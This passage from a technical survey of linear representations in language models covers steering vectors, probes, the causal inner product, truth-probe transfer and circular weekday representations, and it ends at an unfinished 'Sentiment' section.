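| Constant sign | Adding αv makes the model express the concept more on every input |
| Use | The later layers rely on the part of the activation along v when nobody is steering |
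| Selectivity | Adding αv leaves other concepts as they were |

The only strict requirement for a steering vector to work on every input is that its effect always has the same sign. Avoiding side effects also requires selectivity. Separability, a constant shift and the model's use of the direction are reasons to expect a constant sign, but none of them guarantees it.

### How much a fixed direction gives up

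The gradient, which PPLM recomputes for every token, also gives a way to measure the cost of fixing the direction. Let s(h) be a score for the attribute, such as the log-probability of the wanted answer, and let g be its gradient at the steered activation h. For a small coefficient α,

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α g·v

Give v length 1. The dot product is then largest when v points along g, so the best vector for a single input raises the score by α‖g‖. A fixed v has to serve all inputs. Its average gain is α E[g·v], where E stands for the average over inputs, and since v doesn't vary, this equals α (E g)·v. The best fixed vector therefore points along the average gradient and gains α‖E g‖. The ratio

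‖E g‖ / E‖g‖

is the share of the available gain that the best fixed direction keeps.

If half the inputs have gradient (1, 0) and half have (0.6, 0.8), the two gradients are 53 degrees apart. Their average, (0.8, 0.4), has length 0.89, so a fixed direction along it keeps 89% of the gain from steering each input along its own gradient. For a hundred inputs whose gradients are equally long and all at right angles to one another, the average direction keeps only 10%.

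Because the ratio is an average, it can be high even when the vector fails on some inputs. Suppose nine inputs out of ten have gradient (1, 0) and the tenth has (−1, 0). The ratio is 0.8, but the vector lowers the tenth input's score by as much as it raises each of the others. To first order, a prompt is anti-steerable when g·v is negative.

*First-Order Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of averaging to derive steering vectors from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. To first order, an adapter's effect on an activation depends on the input. To get one vector per behaviour, the method takes the mean of these effects over a sample of activations, which is the vector with the smallest average squared distance from the individual effects.

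Of the recipes in the previous section, only training a vector on the model's output uses g. If training starts from v = 0 and maximises the log-probability of the example answers, the first step is in the direction of the average gradient.

### Two extreme cases, and the limits of small pushes

A fixed direction works as well as one computed for each input when the score comes from a two-class linear probe at the steered layer. Every gradient then points along w, as with PPLM's sentiment classifier at its own input, so the ratio is exactly 1. Only the step size varies, because the gradient of log p is (1 − p)w. An activation with p = 0.1 is pushed by 0.9w, and one with p = 0.95 by 0.05w. An input-dependent method can produce directions that differ from a stored one only if its classifier is nonlinear or, as in PPLM, its score comes from further downstream.

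A fixed direction can fail when the gradient changes between inputs. Suppose the score is h₁h₂, the product of two entries of the activation vector, so that it is high when they have the same sign. The gradient is (h₂, h₁), which is (−1, 1) at the point (1, −1) and (1, −1) at the point (−1, 1). If half the inputs sit at each point, the average gradient is zero, and any fixed vector that raises the score for one half lowers it equally for the other, to first order. Steering along a gradient computed for each input would raise the score for both halves.

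All this holds only for small pushes. The largest term the approximation leaves out grows with α², so doubling the coefficient doubles the predicted gain but roughly quadruples the error. In the product example, the direction (1, 1) has no first-order effect at either point, but adding (2, 2) moves the points to (3, 1) and (1, 3) and raises both scores from −1 to 3. A large fixed push can also fail to raise the score when the first-order estimate is a large gain.

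How small a push has to be depends on its direction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated the second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The loss was minus the log-probability of a first token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The sharpest direction they found had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. They attribute the sharp directions to the later layers, which amplify some changes strongly and by amounts that vary from input to input. Typically only 1–5% of a CAA vector's squared length lay along the fifteen sharpest directions, but removing that part cut the curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4.

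### Separable concepts with inconsistent shifts

A probe can be perfectly accurate even when a concept shifts activations in different directions. If the differences within three contrast pairs are (4, 1), (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and the activation without the concept always has 0 as its second entry, a boundary at 0.5 on that entry classifies all six activations correctly. The difference in means is (1.33, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the first two differences and −0.63 with the third.

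Whether this vector steers the third prompt the wrong way depends on how the later layers respond to each entry. If they respond only to the second entry, with gradient (0, 1), adding the vector raises the score by 1 on all three prompts, and the 1.33 in the first entry has no effect. If the gradient at the third prompt points along that prompt's own difference, (−4, 1), the score there falls by 4.33 to first order. Braun takes low directional agreement as a sign that one vector approximates the behaviour poorly. The second case supports this, but the first shows that steering can still work when the differences disagree only in entries that don't affect the score.

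Conversely, a probe can classify poorly even when the concept shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose the first entry ranges evenly from −10 to 10 in texts without the concept, the concept always adds 1 to it, and the other entries carry no information about the concept. The two classes then overlap so much that the best cut-off classifies only 52.5% of activations correctly. A weak probe is therefore poor evidence that steering will fail.

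### Carrying a concept and using it

Probes detect information in an activation whether or not later layers use it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish how the input forms a representation in the activation from how that representation affects the output, and argue that the literature often conflates the two. If later layers didn't use the second entry in the three-pair example, a probe on that entry would still be perfectly accurate, but pushing the activation along it would not change the output.

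A classifier may also learn features that are correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself. Earlier researchers trained separate classifiers to find a concept's subspace (the set of directions that together contain it). *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) instead identifies the subspace from the language model's own output distribution, within a framework that accounts for such correlations. Erasing the subspace removed most of the information about verbal number (singular or plural) and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. In a harder test, editing the subspace precisely set the concept in the next generated word for at least one concept in two language models.

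### Three versions of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, could refer to several of these assumptions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned it into three precise versions and proved how they are related. They work at the very end of the model, where the last activation h meets an output vector γ(y) for each word y in the vocabulary:

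p(y|x) ∝ exp(h·γ(y))

In this framework, a concept is anything that can vary while the rest of the output stays the same. Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" define the concept male-to-female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

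In the subspace version, γ(queen) − γ(king) points the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man) and every other difference of the kind. Call the shared direction u. The measurement version then follows in one line. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the logarithm of the odds for "queen" is

h·γ(queen) − h·γ(king) = c h·u

where c is a positive number that depends on the word pair. So u works as a linear probe. A trained probe might also learn that French texts are mostly about men, if they were, but u contains no such correlation.

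The intervention version needs a vector v to add to h. It should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leave the choice between "king" and "King" alone. Adding v changes the log-odds for each concept in proportion to v·u, so v has to satisfy

v·u > 0 for its own concept, and v·u′ = 0 for every causally separable concept

Suppose the direction for gender is u = (1, 0) and the direction for capital letters is u′ = (1, 1). Adding u to an activation would raise both the gender score and the capitals score by 1. Adding (1, −1) would raise the gender score by 1 and leave the capitals score unchanged, but this vector is 45 degrees away from u. So even in this idealised setting, detecting gender and steering it without affecting capitals require different directions.

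Training doesn't determine which directions are at right angles. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation h by the inverse transpose of A, can change the angles between output vectors but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a generalised dot product uᵀMu′, in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it the causal inner product. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it unites the three versions, because the steering vector is then v = Mu. In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It gives gender and capitals an inner product of 0 and maps u = (1, 0) to v = (1, −1).

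To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that the values of any two separable concepts are independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This assumption still allows a family of matrices. They have no principle for choosing among them, so they use the simplest, the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors. The resulting formula, v = Cov(γ)⁻¹u, resembles discriminant analysis, except that it computes a shift from a detector rather than a detector from a shift between activations.

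They tested the theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical and semantic relations from a standard set of analogies. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs far better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. When they added the male-to-female vector after "Long live the", "queen" rose from fourth most likely continuation to first, and with a slightly larger coefficient "king" fell out of the top five.

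Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, reduces the definition to two conditions that must hold for every context and every positive coefficient. Adding the vector must make its own attribute more likely (constant sign) and leave the probabilities of separable attributes unchanged (selectivity). Xiong also gives each direction a threshold, so that an attribute such as "can fly" covers the part of the space on one side of a flat boundary, and "bird" is the region where several such parts overlap. Some concepts, such as being about an animal, have no natural opposite, and Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the definition to cover these.

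### Why next-token training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains how language models could come to store concepts as directions without being designed to. It uses a deliberately simple account of language, in which each text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. The words so far determine some of these concepts, and the next word determines the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender to the next word. The language model learns one vector for each context and one for each next word, and their dot products determine the probabilities of the next words.

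Their first argument assumes that the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as they would be if gender were independent of all other concepts. The log-odds equal the dot product of the context vector with a word shift, such as "king" minus "queen" or "man" minus "woman". All these shifts must then have the same dot product with every such context vector, so they must be equal, at least within the space that those context vectors span.

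Real concepts are seldom independent, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument, based on gradient descent. When the context already determines a concept's value, every word with the wrong value has probability zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the dot products further apart. The task then becomes separating contexts with one value from contexts with the other. On such tasks, gradient descent is known to converge to the direction with the widest margin. This direction depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for every word pair.

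They prove that in a subproblem with a single concept and fixed context vectors, the cosine similarity between the shifts tends to 1 as training continues indefinitely. If the context vectors are trained as well, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the shift between contexts also lines up with the shift between words.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies, the shifts for a concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In Llama 2 7B, the shift between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned more closely with the French-to-Spanish word direction than with unrelated directions, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the complexity of real language, and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

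### How far the shifts align during training

Networks stop training long before any infinite limit. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly how the alignment develops, in a network simple enough to solve. Their example has objects that are square or round and red or blue. They measure A, the cosine similarity between the shape shift among red objects and the shape shift among blue ones, which is a direct measure of the constant-shift assumption:

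A = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

Here ν compares two sources of variation in the activations. One is shape itself. The other is the interaction of shape with colour, the part of the shape shift that reverses between red and blue objects. For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, training ends at

ν = √(ν_in × ν_out)

with ν_in measured on the inputs and ν_out on the outputs that the network has to learn. If either is zero, A ends at 1. If both are 0.25, A ends at 0.6.

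Yang and colleagues note that ν_out may be appreciable in next-token prediction, because the next word is one draw from many possible ones. On this account, alignment is normally partial and is perfect only in a special case. Partial alignment also loses less of the gain than a cosine similarity of 0.6 may suggest. The average of two equally long shifts with that similarity has a similarity of 0.89 with each, so if the gradients follow the shifts, a fixed direction along the average again keeps 89% of the gain.

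When shape dominates the interaction in the inputs and outputs taken together, A can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. Smaller initial weights make the peak higher, and with very small ones A stays near 1 for so long that a training run of ordinary length would end before the decline. Adding layers raises A's final value if the outputs are better aligned than the inputs.

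The same quantity determines whether a probe trained in one context works in another. If a probe learns shape from red objects only, its error rate on blue ones is about

Φ(−A‖u‖ / 2σ)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the shape shift among blue objects, σ is the spread of their scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose ‖u‖/2σ is 2. The error is 2% when A = 1, 16% when A = 0.5 and 50% when A = 0. In the last case shape may be perfectly separable within each colour, and the red probe is still no better than a coin toss on blue objects.

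Yang and colleagues also prove, assuming very wide networks, that two common nonlinearities, leaky ReLU and the error function, cannot improve a positive alignment and generally weaken it. To test this, they removed the nonlinearity just before the point of measurement in Google's Gemma 4 E2B and measured the alignment for 18 translation concepts, such as English-to-Spanish. The alignment rose for all 18, but the accuracy of probes on new examples improved by only about one percentage point on average.

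The exact solutions rest on strong assumptions, including symmetric data, two concepts and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes still followed the predicted patterns for depth and initial weights, but a large transformer trained on text is much further from meeting these assumptions.

### Where the theory stops short of steering

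The theorems of Park and Jiang cover only the last layer. Their starting formula, in which probabilities come directly from dot products with h, is true nowhere else. There the gradient of the log-odds between "queen" and "king" is γ(queen) − γ(king) in every context, so a constant sign is guaranteed. In a middle layer, where experimenters usually steer, it becomes

Jᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king))

where J is the matrix of rates at which the last activation responds to the steered one. J changes with the input, just as it did for PPLM, and no theorem keeps the resulting gradients aligned. Park and colleagues say themselves that they don't address intermediate layers.

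Lee and colleagues found that, in reported experiments, linear structure tends to be clearest and steering most effective in middle layers, while nonlinear representations appeared most often in the last layer. They list the reason as an open problem. They also show that the three versions can be connected at any layer, since adding αv raises the reading h·v by α‖v‖². But this is true of any vector v, including a random one, and it doesn't establish how the model's output will change.

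Another objection is that nearly perpendicular concept directions may be weak evidence for selectivity. Park and colleagues found that most pairs of separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under their causal inner product. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016. Lee and colleagues add that whitening, which rescales the space by its covariance much as the causal inner product does, can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

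The objection shows convincingly that small cosines don't prove a model has sorted its concepts by meaning. But it doesn't apply to the finding that word pairs for one concept align with each other, which Park and colleagues did compare with random pairs, or to the effect of the added vectors on the next word. Accidental near-orthogonality is also still useful for steering, because a push along one direction then has little effect on any other given direction, although small effects on thousands of concepts could add up.

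Yao, Li and Liu raise a more basic problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). They argue that "linear" has no fixed meaning until we specify which transformations of the space only change how it is described. Steering vectors and probe weights behave differently under such transformations. If a matrix A multiplies all activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, but probe weights w must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same readings. For example, if v and w are both (1, 1) and A stretches the second entry tenfold, v becomes (1, 10) and w becomes (1, 0.1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.2.

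The similarity between a probe and a steering vector depends on a choice of geometry that papers rarely state. The difference in means requires no such choice, but PCA does, because finding the direction of greatest variation requires a way to compare lengths in different directions. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but they ask anyone who claims more to show that the claim holds across training runs. This matters less to someone who only wants to steer the model at hand, because they only need the vector to change that model's text as intended.

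### A hypothesis about one model, layer, feature and dataset

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier. Many of the papers they classified rely on the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors without testing it. Following Lewis Smith, they distinguish a strong form, in which all the features that a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Concepts with circular representations, such as the days of the week, refute the strong form. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the linear features.

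They propose stating the hypothesis for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. The feature has to be specific because two studies of "gender" may examine different things, such as noun pairs like "king" and "queen" in one and biased sentences about nurses in the other. The claim must also specify whether it concerns formation or use. Formation requires a linear readout Wh + b whose average error on the dataset stays within a stated tolerance. Use requires that a specified change to the activation produce the corresponding change in the model's output.

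A steering claim in this form might be that adding a certain vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B makes the model choose the delayed reward on a given set of questions. Such a claim can turn out to be false, and even if it holds, extending it to another layer or another kind of text requires a new test. Because the formation condition uses an average, it can also hold when the readout is wrong on a minority of inputs. A claim that a vector works on every input therefore needs the constant sign as a separate condition, checked prompt by prompt.

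## Probe studies of which concepts are linearly separable

Probe studies test whether a concept is linearly separable in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Researchers collect texts labelled for the concept and record the model's activations at a chosen layer and token position. They train a linear probe on most of these activations and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the probe labels the held-out texts correctly, a flat boundary separates the activations by label in that dataset.

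A probe can score well even if the network has not learned the concept, so careful studies include controls. A probe trained on a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the input alone. Always guessing the most common label gives another baseline. A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear probe would miss. Testing the probe on other topics or phrasings shows whether it learned the concept or something that happened to occur with it in the training texts.

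None of these controls can show that the model uses the information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes this limit as inherent to probing.

### Word analogies

Early evidence for concept directions came from word embeddings, which give each word one vector whatever sentence it appears in. The usual test is an analogy, "a is to b as c is to what?" The program computes

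emb(b) − emb(a) + emb(c)

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. It can get from "man" to "woman" by way of "king" and "queen" only if the two shifts are nearly equal. Analogies therefore test for a constant shift, not just separability.

Lee and colleagues note that the GloVe embeddings, published in 2014, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on BATS, a larger set with more kinds of relation. Evidently, many relations don't correspond to a constant shift in GloVe, though some do.

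### Whose disc is it?

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) tested whether a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello would represent the state of the board. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and a move flips any enemy discs that it encloses. The model learned to produce legal moves without being given the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of each square from the model's activations with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly.

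Nanda and colleagues then probed the same model, labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white. They tested the probes on 1,000 games kept out of training.

| Probe | Accuracy at the first layer | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
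| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%, and guessing each square's most common state at each move scored 61.8%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If m is 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and t is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, then the disc is black when the product mt is 1. No weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as mt in all four cases. In the earlier example, the same kind of product meant that every small fixed push helped half the inputs and harmed the other half.

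The colour probe that scored 75% may have learned little about colour. Averaged over a full game, a little under half the squares are empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 73%. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer.

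The choice of labels also matters in ordinary language models. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and asked about one of the people. The activation at the end of the prompt varied with the position of the relevant fact in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average activation for each position explained 66% of the variation between questions in lists with new names, while averages based on the person explained none of it. Position explained less in Llama 3.1 8B (49%) and Gemma 3 4B (29%). A researcher who looked only for a "Bob" direction could wrongly conclude that the model had no consistent direction for choosing between the facts.

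### Does a truth probe work on other statements?

Truth is a harder case because it correlates with many other properties. For example, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of statements about cities and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to them. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since a model tends to assign a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false.

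To test whether truth probes only detect how likely a text is, one study trained control probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in 10,000 texts that made no factual claims. These probes did well at separating some true and false statements, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be unlikely. Likelihood therefore can't explain all the success of truth probes.

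Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transferred well between topics in larger models. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model they shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts linearly, though they can't distinguish truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed, with such simple statements.

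Levinstein and Herrmann found that adding "not" to statements could make earlier truth probes fail. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that such failures depend more on the language model than on the type of probe. The paper takes probes trained on affirmative statements and tests them on negated statements about the same topics.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that performance also depends on the layer. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

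A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, because it had learned a direction whose meaning reversed with the word "not". Testing it only on statements of the original form would not have revealed this. In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

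Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements. One task was to judge whether "exactly 2" of five listed cities were in Germany. Probes trained on simple city facts transferred well to negated and combined facts in later layers, but poorly to this counting task. A probe trained on counts of two cities did little better, with an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on those lists. Transfer also fell as arithmetic equations gained operations.

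Adding "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced a probe direction nearly at right angles to the one trained without it. Such instructions also improved some transfer between tasks. At layer 25, they raised the score of probes trained on one-operation equations from 0.96 to 1.0 on the simpler factual tasks. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not account for all of the decline.

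### Probes for a model's own mistakes

A user may care more about whether the model's own answer is correct than whether a supplied statement is true. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), using seven question sets that covered general knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred among three general-knowledge sets but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and the biology or mathematics sets.

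Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of the sets and tested them on the seventh, where they did substantially worse than a probe trained on that set. No weighted combination of the six separate probe directions matched that probe's performance either.

They describe most of the directions as nearly orthogonal, but their criterion is a cosine similarity below 0.5. That allows angles down to 60 degrees, whereas random directions are close to 90 degrees apart, so "orthogonal" is too strong for some of these pairs.

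There is also a more basic problem with inferring a different concept direction from a different probe. Suppose the earlier two-dimensional example is one task, and a second task has the same shift between the classes but with the variances of the two entries swapped. Linear discriminant analysis gives

first task: (0.5, 8)  second task: (8, 0.5)

The two probe vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.12. If the noise is Gaussian, each has an AUROC of 0.998 on its own task and 0.77 on the other. Yet the difference in means is the same in both tasks, and using it as the probe would give an AUROC of 0.91 on both. So when a logistic regression probe transfers poorly, that is good evidence against relying on it for other tasks, but weaker evidence that one steering vector can't work in both.

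*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examines definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth, and finds truth directions ranging from domain-specific to shared across domains. Training after the initial next-word stage rearranges these directions, so that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. A general direction may therefore exist even when a probe trained on a single domain misses it.

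### How a conversation can reverse the labels

A direction can also change its relation to the truth within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B. They appended a yes-or-no question to the conversation, supplied each answer in turn and recorded the activation at "Yes" or "No". The probe gave each answer a score φ, and they added up its preference for the correct answers:

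margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)]

A negative margin means that, overall, the probe ranks the answers backwards.

The first test used a prompt declaring an "opposite day", on which the model should give wrong answers. After a few exchanges, the margin for basic science questions turned negative. One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained new probes on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that the direction had to separate true answers from false ones in both.

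The new probes still failed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant made increasingly extravagant claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The probe continued to rank answers to general science questions correctly, but its margin on questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%.

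Replaying a dialogue that another model had written was enough to cause the reversal. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, which suggests that the reversal comes from the role the model is playing rather than from the subject alone. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

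These tests used only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be extreme. The results still show that good performance on short prompts, even with an adversarial control, doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep measuring the same concept during a conversation. The science questions also show why testing only one set of statements late in a conversation may miss the problem.

### Facts that appear together often

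Frequency in the training data may explain why some concepts are linear and others aren't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. They approximated the path from subject to answer by

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation at the subject in a middle layer and o is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples per relation. This is a looser condition than a constant shift, because W can change different subjects in different ways.

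The study's main score tests whether an edit based on this approximation makes the model give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar. This is a stricter test than a probe's accuracy. Across relations and stages of training, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text, and 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone.

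On average, the edits worked more than 90% of the time above a threshold of about 1,000 joint appearances per pair for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. In the copies of OLMo released from different stages of training, relations that had passed this threshold early were already linear early.

The relation between stars and their constellations was an exception to the usual link between knowing a fact and representing it linearly. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training data. The model can evidently retrieve these facts in some way that one linear map doesn't capture.

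The study suggests extra caution with concepts that are rare in the training text. It doesn't prove that frequency causes linearity, which Lee and colleagues list as an open question. It also doesn't give a threshold for concepts like politeness or refusal, which have no subject and answer to count.

### Why no single vector means "the next day"

The days of the week are easy to separate but don't lie along a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such concepts by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. They found groups in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in which the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months.

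If Monday is day 0, day k has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

so each day is 51.4 degrees further round than the last. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step between them is (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43), which makes that step (0, −0.87). The two steps have a cosine similarity of −0.90, so they point in nearly opposite directions.

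Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22). This point is almost twice as far from Friday as Thursday is, and its angle has moved back towards Wednesday's. Averaging the seven day-to-day steps doesn't help either, because they form a closed loop and so their average is exactly zero.

A fixed vector can still push towards Friday. The arrow from the centre of the circle to Friday does this from any day, if the coefficient is large enough. A linear probe can also pick out any one day perfectly, because a straight line can cut one corner off a seven-sided figure. Only the concept "one day later" lacks a common direction. It needs a rotation, which changes each activation by a different amount:

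h′ = Rh, where R has rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62)

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B seem to use the circles that represent days of the week in their activations. They correctly answered 31 and 29 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

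Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather shifted the position about as much. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

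They also compared the days in excerpts from ordinary web pages by swapping the final weekday for each of the others. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together without changing their arrangement. Once they subtracted this shared shift, the typical scatter within each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The step from Monday to Tuesday should therefore be fairly consistent from text to text, though it differs from the step from Thursday to Friday. A program could store seven vectors and choose one according to the current day, a very simple kind of input-dependent steering.

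Numbers combine a line with a circle. Lee and colleagues list evidence for spiral representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B during two-digit addition. A simple spiral that turns once every ten numbers would place the number n at

(cn, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

where c sets the spacing along the line. Adding 10 always shifts this point by (10c, 0, 0), so a fixed vector would work. Adding 5 shifts 0 by (5c, −2, 0) but shifts 5 by (5c, 2, 0). The first entry still increases steadily, so a probe for larger numbers could be accurate even though no single vector adds exactly 5.

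Engels and colleagues point out that the circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace. The representation is therefore linear in a wider sense, and a linear probe with two outputs can recover the position on the circle.

### Why the middle layers look most linear

Probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, but the theorems of Park and Jiang cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, in which probes and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. In other studies, probes for places and dates stopped improving about halfway through the network.

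Part of the explanation may be that the theorems concern contrasts between possible next words, while many probes look for other concepts. At the full stop after "The city of Paris is in France", the next word need not depend on whether the statement was true. The last layer therefore need not represent truth linearly to predict that word, and the theorems don't imply that it will. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't cover why the middle layers would represent such concepts linearly.

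No single middle layer is best for every probe. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts approached perfect scores in the early to middle layers, while those for arithmetic and longer counting tasks improved much later in the network. A layer chosen using facts about cities may therefore be too early for detecting whether a sum is correct.

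## Interventions on single concepts

A probe can find information in an activation that the model never uses. To test use, an experimenter changes the activation and watches whether the output changes. Adding a vector tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour, and projecting the direction out tests whether the model depends on it. Directional patching is a gentler test. It replaces only the component along v̂ with the value that component has on another input:

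h′ = h + ((h_other − h)·v̂) v̂

Suppose h comes from "This movie was great" and h_other from "This movie was terrible". The patched activation is the same as h except for its component along v̂, which comes from h_other. The model produces that component when it processes the second sentence, whereas adding a large vector can move an activation to a region that ordinary text never reaches.

Interventions can also mislead. Almost any large enough change to an activation alters the text, so experimenters repeat the test with random vectors of equal length. This control is fairly weak because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction the later layers respond to. A stricter control reverses the sign of the concept vector, which keeps its length and the line it lies on. Held-out prompts show whether the effect extends beyond the words used to find the direction. Tests of unrelated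 abilities reveal false successes, such as a "truthfulness" vector that makes the model answer every question with "no comment".

### Sentiment

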